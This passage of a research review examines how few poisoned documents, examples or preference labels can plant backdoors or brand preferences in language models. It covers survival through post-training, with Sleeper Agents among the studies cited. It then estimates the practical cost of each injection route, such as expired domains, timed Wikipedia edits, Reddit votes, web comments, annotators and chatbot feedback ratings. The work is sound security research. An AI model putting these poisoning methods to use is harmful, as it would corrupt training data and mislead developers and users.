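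Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, and the documents had no effect in any of them. These documents were much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully comparable. Hu and colleagues report that 50,000 of their documents made up 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 200 tokens each. Their 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250. But even 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, and the success rate of 92.7% required about 100 million tokens. An attacker would evidently need far more than 250 documents to plant this behaviour reliably in models of this size.

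Harder behaviours may need more poisoned documents, but still a nearly constant number across model sizes. Hu and colleagues' data cannot show whether this is true. The researchers put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger in the training data for each of three model sizes, and trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size. The success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one training run, and elsewhere in the study, success rates ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs of the 1.7B model with identical settings.

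### A preference with no trigger

A company that wants a chatbot to favour its products would have no use for a trigger, and its poisoned documents would have to compete with honest text about the same products. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used short texts, like those people post in comment sections, that favoured Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault, or Pfizer over Moderna.

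The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison favoured the attacker's brand 52% to 55% of the time.

The researchers set the poison as a share of the training text, so larger models received more of it. Their results can nevertheless be compared at nearly equal amounts:

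| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709M | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65M | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709M | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poisoned text produced similar shifts, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text overall. The larger corpus presumably contained more unpoisoned text about Boeing and Airbus, but this seems to have offered little protection. The two models in each comparison differ in size, so the larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset some of the dilution.

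These shifts also don't show that a chatbot would recommend Boeing to everyone. The test questions resembled the poisoned ones, and the researchers measured the probabilities of prepared sentences instead of asking the models for advice. The shifts in the table come from models that had completed only pretraining.

### Whether the behaviour survives post-training

People mostly use chatbots that have gone through post-training, the stages of fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining. Souly and colleagues measured their 72 gibberish models without any post-training. The evidence on whether pretraining backdoors survive it comes mostly from smaller models and differs by behaviour:

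| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived, even at a 0.001% share |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent effect on safety |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9B | Switch to German after a trigger | Almost disappeared |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3B | Preference for a brand | Mostly disappeared in the larger models |
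| Hu and colleagues | 4B | Running a malicious command after a trigger | Survived, strongly with the file path |

Part of the disagreement may come from what the post-training taught. Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor by fine-tuning Pythia on up to 2,000 examples in which the user asked a question in German and the model answered in English. These examples directly countered the planted behaviour, just as the safety training in Zhang and colleagues' study countered compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary post-training contains nothing comparable to stop a model from producing gibberish after a rare string, or an agent from running a particular command when it sees a certain file path.

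Zhang and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the failure of their harmful-request backdoor. The trigger still changed the models' replies, often making them incoherent. A more capable model might have learned to give a coherent harmful answer.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team planted two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, and both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those with hidden step-by-step reasoning. But the team inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues object that this required a large amount of malicious data at a stage an outsider may not be able to reach. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove an established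 backdoor, but leaves open whether a few hundred web pages would establish one that strong.

The effect of model size after post-training is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same poisoned text. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse. Their 65M model kept about 40% of the shift in brand preference after fine-tuning, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%, even though the larger models were trained on more poisoned data.

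The form of the poison might explain some of this contrast. Hu and colleagues think sample conversations teach a pattern of response, which later chat training overwrites, while prose statements teach something closer to a fact. Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions and answers. But the gibberish poison in Zhang and colleagues' study also consisted of questions and answers, and it survived, so form cannot be the whole explanation.

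### From 13 billion parameters to commercial models

Developers train commercial models on far more text. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be about 38 times as large as the one Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. The 250 poisoned documents in that experiment amounted to one per billion tokens, but in the larger corpus they would amount to only one per 40 billion. The slow decline under clean training had little effect across the shorter gaps, but it might matter more across gaps forty times as long. Greater efficiency in larger models would counteract this. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

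Commercial training also differs in its stages. Hu and colleagues note that developers increasingly follow the main part of pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that nobody knows how such a phase changes the effect of poisoned documents. Their results showed no sign of levelling off as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, so they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though they lacked the resources to test this.

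Developers could test, at little extra cost, how much poison a backdoor needs to survive training. Zhang and colleagues propose that they plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, using a different amount of poison for each, and check which ones still work at the end. The developers would know every trigger, so they could measure survival at each stage without searching for an unknown attack.

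## Can one person get enough material into the training data?

In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider has to place them on the web, wait for someone to collect them, and hope the text survives the cleaning that follows. How hard this is depends on whether the attacker buys an abandoned website, edits Wikipedia, gathers votes for a link, or comments on other people's pages.

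### Buying lapsed web addresses

Some image collections are too large or too legally risky to distribute, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names later expire, and anyone can buy an expired name and serve different images from the same addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such lists. At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost less than $60 a year. New lists were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its sites had already lapsed when it came out. On that day, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

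The researchers bought six domains from each list and counted how often people downloaded the collections. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error messages. They tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen images, they replaced 1,000 pictures hosted on domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total, and left the captions unchanged. The model they trained on this copy gave six of the ten images the wrong label the researchers had chosen. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this method and found none.

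Dataset makers have partly fixed the problem. Six of the collections now come with a hash for each image, a fingerprint computed from the file, and the most popular download program can reject files that don't match. The check is optional because it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three collections released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes at all.

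Most text for language models comes from archives such as Common Crawl, which stores the pages it collects. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore influence later crawls but can't alter text already in the archive.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Developers who train on Wikipedia generally use the full copies it publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying process reaches an article first, the vandalised text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In 18 months of editing history, about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

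The researchers used these two measurements to estimate that an attacker who tried to alter every English article once would get at least 6.5% of them into the copy. They made no edits, and they expected the real figure to be lower because Wikipedia limits the rate of editing and blocks abusive users. An attacker who needed only 250 altered articles would have to make about 3,800 attempts at the same success rate, which is far fewer but still a conspicuous amount of vandalism.

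Later papers report this estimate in a stronger form. Souly and colleagues cite it as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an openly published training corpus. Carlini and colleagues give 6.5% as a share of articles and do not mention Dolma. Zhang and colleagues calculated the 0.27% figure by multiplying 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data. A share of articles equals a share of tokens only if the altered articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all their text, so 0.27% is better read as an upper limit. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus's 2025 successor.

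Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers reverse about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so applying a day's corrections would remove most of it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the procedure.

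### Languages with few writers

The same calculation for 35 other languages gave shares from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Small editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each page will be copied. Developers also depend more on Wikipedia in languages that have little other text online. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

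One person may supply a large share of the text in a small Wikipedia edition without careful timing. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, many of them in English with altered spelling. The teenager meant no harm, and the articles had stood for years because few Scots speakers were checking them. A model that learned Scots mainly from that edition would have learned much of it from one contributor. Graf and colleagues expect deliberate poisoning to be easier in languages with little available text, because an attacker needs to add less to dominate it.

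### When votes decide what gets in

Reddit users' links and votes determined which web pages OpenAI collected to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes collecting every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The team took this score as a sign that other people had found the page interesting, educational or funny. The resulting collection, WebText, began with 45 million links and ended with slightly over 8 million documents after the team removed duplicates and cleaned the text.

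Reddit starts each post with one point from its author, so two more votes were enough to reach the threshold if nobody voted against it. The threshold applied to each link separately, so the same two voters could have admitted 250 pages or 25,000. The author could also have cast both votes from spare accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI could have planned this against GPT-2, because the links stop at December 2017 and the company published the rule in 2019. Anyone who reuses the published rule for a new collection faces that risk.

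Heavy Reddit users affected GPT-2 in a different way, through its vocabulary, which gives frequent strings of characters their own tokens. One of those tokens is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a prolific poster in a forum where people count upwards one number at a time. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat the name in early 2023, it reliably answered "distribute", according to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). The *Glitch token catalog*, which counts how often GPT-2's tokens occur in a public recreation of WebText, found that most of the tokens known for such failures are rare there. The failure probably occurred because the name was common in the text OpenAI used to choose the vocabulary but rare in the training text, so the model hardly learned what the token meant. The poster wrote enough to get the name into the vocabulary but gained no control over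 what the model said.

### What cleaning removes

Developers now rely heavily on automatic filters to select web text. Graf and colleagues simulated how many promotional comments would get through the public filters used for Dolma 3. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive, replaced real comments with their own in stored copies of the pages, and ran the cleaning steps. They also confirmed on private test sites that automated software could post comments without logging in. Applied to 100,000 pages, their rates give these numbers:

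| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages in the sample | 100,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3,400 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 134 |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting. However, most of those pages would have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would have to try only about 6,300.

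Other factors make the attack harder. The simulation didn't include moderators or spam protection. It also started with pages already in the archive, so it ignored the chance that Common Crawl never returns to a page after the attacker posts. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match theirs, and would have to try more than 200,000 pages with comment sections.

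The filters did little to single out the planted comments. About 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the quality of the article above it.

Removing duplicates made no difference to the comments either, because the program compared whole documents, and two different articles remain different even if the same comment appears under both. But deduplication could reduce 250 identical pages to one. Only distinct documents therefore count toward the number an attacker needs, though language models now make it easy to vary the wording.

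Fluent text is the most likely to survive data cleaning. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for improbable text could catch gibberish, but that false claims and product recommendations in ordinary English would probably pass. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false or promotional claims. The 250-document result concerns gibberish, the kind of poison that cleaning is most likely to remove. Fine-tuning may later remove much of the effect of promotional text that gets through.

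Graf and colleagues concluded that attackers could not use online advertisements to get material into the training data. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites, but the plain text that crawlers collect does not include the advert's content.

### Pages a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots also search the web while answering and base the reply on a few pages they find. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model. A single page can determine the answer if the search returns it, but its influence ends when the page disappears or better ones outrank it. 404 Media reported that Google told users to add glue to a sauce, repeating one Reddit user's joke. Google's AI summaries draw on search results, so the joke did not need to be in any model's training data.

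Press accounts of the Pravda network often blur this distinction. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and they put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. The Decoder reports that the audit used 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers.

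Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages.

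The two audits used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% does not show that either figure is wrong. NewsGuard's methods probably raised its figure. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts tried to provoke falsehoods or stated them as fact, that NewsGuard counted some cautious answers as disinformation, and that it would not release the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues describe their own study as small. Both audits asked only about subjects on which this propaganda exists, so neither figure estimates how often people encounter it in everyday use.

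A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day can be the first to write about an invented event, and reliable outlets have no reason to cover one that didn't happen. Lawfare describes how false stories spread this way across fringe sites until AI systems repeat them. But if data voids are the explanation, the network should have little influence on well-covered subjects, much as fake profiles had the most effect on films with few ratings.

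No one has proven that any of this text changed a model through training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says developers' training data include the network's articles, and the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes the same claim. But the passage Meduza quotes from NewsGuard refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic are more cautious, and refer to the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. A link to a Pravda site in an answer suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page. Better evidence of training would come from asking the same questions with web search switched off, and from comparing models trained before and after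 the network published a particular story.

Willison (2026) describes firms that sell "generative engine optimization", which means helping clients' websites appear more often in chatbots' answers. He also reports that ChatGPT now makes heavy use of searches restricted to a single named website. If a chatbot chooses trusted sites in this way, one post on a site it already consults may help a propagandist more than 150 unknown websites.

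## How few bad examples or labels can corrupt fine-tuning?

Contractors, volunteers and companies that supply datasets give their work directly to the developer instead of waiting for a crawler to find it. That work goes into a dataset far smaller than the pretraining corpus. They can corrupt the dataset by writing bad examples for the model to imitate, or by marking the worse of two answers as better.

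### Bad examples to imitate

Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing a trigger with a harmful answer. For every poisoned example, they added one in which a harmful question without the trigger received a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless questions and answers. As the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the backdoor worked.

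The researchers fitted an equation to these results. For *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it is

*attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^k*.

According to this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. These counts are rough, since the researchers warn that other equations could describe the same results, and their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the actual runs needed.

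Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to plant a backdoor that switches its answers from English to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. If each contractor writes 100 examples, one dishonest contractor out of ten could plant this backdoor in the smallest dataset, and one out of a thousand could plant it in the largest.

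The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. It also took more poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests than to make Llama comply. The researchers could not determine why the models differed, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service fine-tunes models. *The 'Sure' Trap* and *SilentCall* report similar results, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters for other models too.

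### Poison placed first, last or at random

A contributor seldom controls the order in which a developer uses the data. Souly and colleagues compared three orders and found that the attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random. Developers who shuffle their data therefore give an attacker the most favourable of the three orders.

Placing all the poisoned examples last worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. It worked poorly when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the model then barely changes in the final steps.

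When the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The results with less clean training are harder to interpret because the paper's text says 20 poisoned examples could be enough at the start but not at the end, while one chart's caption describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective. The researchers suspect that training on clean examples first makes the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation for why.

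A developer could use this by finishing with data from a trusted source. Training that contradicts the planted behaviour works much faster than training on ordinary clean data. The researchers took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the success rate below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted would not know which examples to write.

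### Poison that spreads between tasks

An attacker who poisons the data for only a few tasks in a fine-tuning set can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks, as Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. To make the models judge any text that mentioned James Bond as positive, they put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets. They tested the models on thirteen other tasks, such as detecting threats and hate speech, using negative texts with the name inserted. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models misclassified nearly all of these texts as positive.

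As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, were enough for a consistent effect. With that number, the 3B model made more than twice as many errors as the 770M model. The researchers chose examples that mentioned the name repeatedly and whose wording a model would classify as negative, then labelled them positive. They also tested correctly labelled texts that were only slightly positive. A reviewer checking each label would find nothing wrong with those.

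### How a bad label passes through a reward model

A preference label records only that an annotator judged answer A better than answer B. Developers train the reward model to give each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices:

*probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))*

The reward model predicts annotators' preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses to rank models. If it scores a refusal at 1 and a harmful answer at −1, it predicts an 88% chance that an annotator will prefer the refusal. Each label corrects the model with a strength of one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so a label that favours the refusal has a strength of 0.12, while one that favours the harmful answer has a strength of 0.88. If the labels that favour harmful answers all come with a trigger, the reward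 model can fit both sets of labels by scoring harmful answers highly only when the trigger is present.

In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. The annotator does not control these answers. If the chatbot refuses 999 times out of 1,000 even when the trigger is present, the corrupted reward model can reward only one harmful answer.

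Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured both stages in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to avoid harm. They added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the label in a random subset of these comparisons. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model then scored the safer answer higher, and whether the backdoor appeared in the chatbot after one pass of reinforcement learning.

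| Share of labels poisoned | Labels poisoned (approximate) | Safer answer scored higher, no trigger | Safer answer scored higher, with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 75% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 1,275 | 74% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 2,125 | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74% | 27% | Yes, stronger |

Reversing 212 labels (0.5%) made the reward model favour the more harmful answer in most of the triggered tests, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary prompts. Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as many. A 13-billion-parameter chatbot also became vulnerable at about 5%.

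The researchers assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning. Each poisoned label therefore also gave the chatbot another triggered prompt on which a harmful answer would earn a high score. A developer who used different prompts for reinforcement learning would remove the attacker's added advantage.

### Whether count or share matters for labels

The 5% figure is difficult to apply to other datasets. In a dataset of a million comparisons, an attacker would need 50,000 labels if the share matters, but about 2,100 (0.2%) if the count matters. All the runs in the table used the same dataset, so they don't show which one matters. Souly and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies they reviewed, including those on preference data, tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

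Rando and Tramèr offer one piece of evidence that the share of poisoned labels matters, rather than the number. When they poisoned 3% of the labels and ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, the backdoor appeared but was weaker than with 5% and a single pass, even though the chatbot was trained on more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, against 2,125). But half of the 2,550 were repeats, and the reward model was trained on only 1,275 poisoned labels, so its scores were less thoroughly corrupted. The number of distinct poisoned labels could therefore also explain the result.

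### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, omits the reward model and trains the chatbot on the annotators' comparisons. It adjusts the chatbot to increase this quantity:

*β × [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]*

Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, *p₀* is that probability before this training, and *β* controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. If an annotator chooses a harmful answer, training favours that exact text over the alternative, even if the chatbot would never have written it by itself. DPO therefore probably needs fewer bad labels.

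The experiments support this only for an attacker who can choose which labels to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO using Anthropic's comparisons and the same method of adding a trigger and reversing the label. When they chose comparisons at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of them, about the same share as Rando and Tramèr found. They then trained a chatbot on the clean data and used it to find the comparisons whose reversed labels would contradict it most. When they poisoned 212 of these, or 0.5% of the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 chatbot's answers to prompts containing the trigger at 3.42 out of 5. Poisoning 4% at random gave 3.43, and poisoning 0.5% at random gave 2.26.

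Those scores come from five passes over the data. After two passes, the 212 chosen labels had almost no more effect than 212 random ones. Rando and Tramèr's main runs used one pass of reinforcement learning, and a second pass reduced the share they needed, so the methods can't be compared directly even where they appear to tie, at 4% to 5%. In their experiments, choosing the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model only slightly more than choosing at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two-stage process protects against carefully chosen labels.

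Few attackers could choose labels this way, because it requires access to the whole dataset and a model trained on it. A dataset supplier might have both, but an annotator would not. The most useful comparisons also differed between models. Llama 2's hardly overlapped with Mistral's or Gemma's, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

The same share of poisoned data can also affect different models very differently. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models on preference data in which 3% of the comparisons promoted a name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, after a trigger. On average across four names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in one 14B model and by less than one point in a 9B model. Size did not explain the differences. The average rise was 67 points for the 7B version of Llama 2 but only 12 for the 13B version.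 The effect also varied by name. In the 7B version, the rise was 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla. A threshold measured on one model and one behaviour therefore does not reliably predict the threshold for another.

### Labels that work without a trigger

In many annotation jobs, the worker sees a finished prompt and can't add a trigger to it. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model generally harmful was much harder without a trigger. They had to reverse about 25% of the comparisons even when they chose which ones to reverse, and about 50% when they picked them at random. Without a trigger to set them apart, the reversed labels directly contradict the honest ones.

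Chatbots are less resistant to poisoning that promotes a brand. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot mention names such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell favourably or unfavourably in answer to any question. They added 3,500 poisoned comparisons (1% of the total) to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset of 44,000. They also added the promotional answers to the examples the chatbot learned to imitate. In each of three rounds, the chatbot wrote 32 answers per prompt and then trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

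The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset. When the aim was praise, the chatbot usually mentioned the name in at least 95% of its best answers. That would be conspicuous, since most of the questions had nothing to do with the brand. Criticism was harder to produce, and in five cases no more than 3% of answers contained it. Honest annotators had presumably made few comparisons about these brands, so there was little honest data to outweigh the poisoned data.

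These experiments also show that both stages affect whether an attack succeeds. Every attack succeeded if the chatbot produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. For an attack to succeed, the reward model generally had to prefer the promotional answer to the original good one at least 82.8% of the time. A reward model trained on clean data seldom chose the promotional answers unless most of the 32 contained the name. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore advise developers to get the two kinds of data from different sources, so that one supplier can't corrupt both.

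Filtering is less reliable. Wan and colleagues could remove many of their poisoned examples by discarding the training examples that were hardest for the model to fit, but this also removed a moderate amount of good data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this on preference data, it missed most of the poisoned examples. Filters based on unusual clusters in the model's internal representations also failed.

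### How many annotators make up 1%?

The number of people it takes to supply a given share of the labels depends on how evenly annotators divide the work. Anthropic's harmlessness dataset contains 42,537 comparisons, and for each one a single annotator wrote the prompt and judged both answers. The table uses that total as an example, with invented workforces, and assumes that dishonest annotators poison every label they supply.

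| Invented workforce | Labels per person | People needed for 1% | People needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 annotators, equal work | 43 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 annotators, equal work | 425 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 annotators, equal work | 1,063 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 annotators, of whom 20 do 80% of the work: one of the 20 | 1,701 | 1 | 2 |
| The same workforce: one of the other 80 | 106 | 4 | 20 |

Rando and Tramèr say that controlling 5% of the data is probably impractical for an attacker. That is reasonable if it means recruiting 50 of 1,000 annotators, but much less so if two busy annotators supply 8% of the data. A developer who knows only the size of the workforce can't tell which situation applies. Limiting how many labels one person can supply would reduce the risk, but the developer would then have to recruit more people, any of whom could be dishonest.

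An annotator who poisons every label is also easier to catch. If each attacker reversed only one label in ten to avoid attention, reaching 5% would take 13 of the 20 busiest annotators instead of two. Giving some comparisons to a second person would expose a careless attacker, although honest annotators also disagree fairly often. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the answers. The person who inserts the trigger would then not control its label, so the attack would need two cooperating annotators whom the developer happened to pair.

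## Can an ordinary user shift a chatbot with ratings alone?

Several attacks on preference data assume that the attacker supplies the answers as well as the labels. An ordinary chatbot user can only write a prompt and then like or dislike the model's reply. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, found that users could not revise a rating after submitting it, and that sending the same prompt again would probably produce a different reply.

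Developers have had two reasons to treat user ratings as low-risk. Other people's ratings should dilute any one person's, and earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions with a simulated attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies.

### Getting the false answer, then rewarding it

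A user can't reward an answer that the model never gives. If someone asks about an invented animal, a chatbot will normally reply that it has no information about it, and liking that reply doesn't help the attacker. The attacker in this study therefore words the prompt so that the model gives either a true answer or a false one, more or less at random, and likes the false answer when it appears. The attacker hopes that after the developer trains on these ratings, the model will give the false answer to people who ask the plain question.

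The researchers trained their models mainly with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method that learns from single likes and dislikes and does not need pairs of answers. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce this loss:

*loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)), where r = ln(p / p₀)*

Here *f* is 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, and *p*, *p₀* and *β* mean the same as in the DPO formula. The function *σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *z* measures how far the chatbot's answers to that prompt have shifted overall since training started. When training starts, *p* equals *p₀*, so *r* and *z* are zero and every rating has a loss of 0.5. If *β* is 0.1, as in the experiments, and we ignore *z*, raising the probability of a liked answer from 50% to 75% lowers the loss to about 0.49.

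How far a like can move the model depends on how probable the answer already was. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. A like shifts the balance towards the false answer with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, because an answer that the model was certain to give has no room to become more likely. But the attacker can like the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*):

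| Chance of the false answer | Average push per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

An even chance gives the attacker 25 times as much influence per attempt as a chance of 1%. Disliking the true answer whenever it appears doubles every figure in the table, so an even chance is still best.

Getting a model to give the false answer about half the time was easy. Of two freely downloadable models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it in 47% of attempts and Zephyr-7B included it in 68% of its replies. GPT-5, a commercial model that the researchers tested but did not train, gave it in 43% of 150 attempts. At GPT-5's rate, a user who rated only the false answers would need about 465 attempts to give 200 likes, which would take nearly eight hours at one attempt a minute.

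### What 200 ratings changed

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B and checked the results on Qwen. They usually trained on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary requests. They tried to make the model present invented animals as real, present false financial headlines as true (such as an emergency interest-rate rise by the US Federal Reserve), and write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website.

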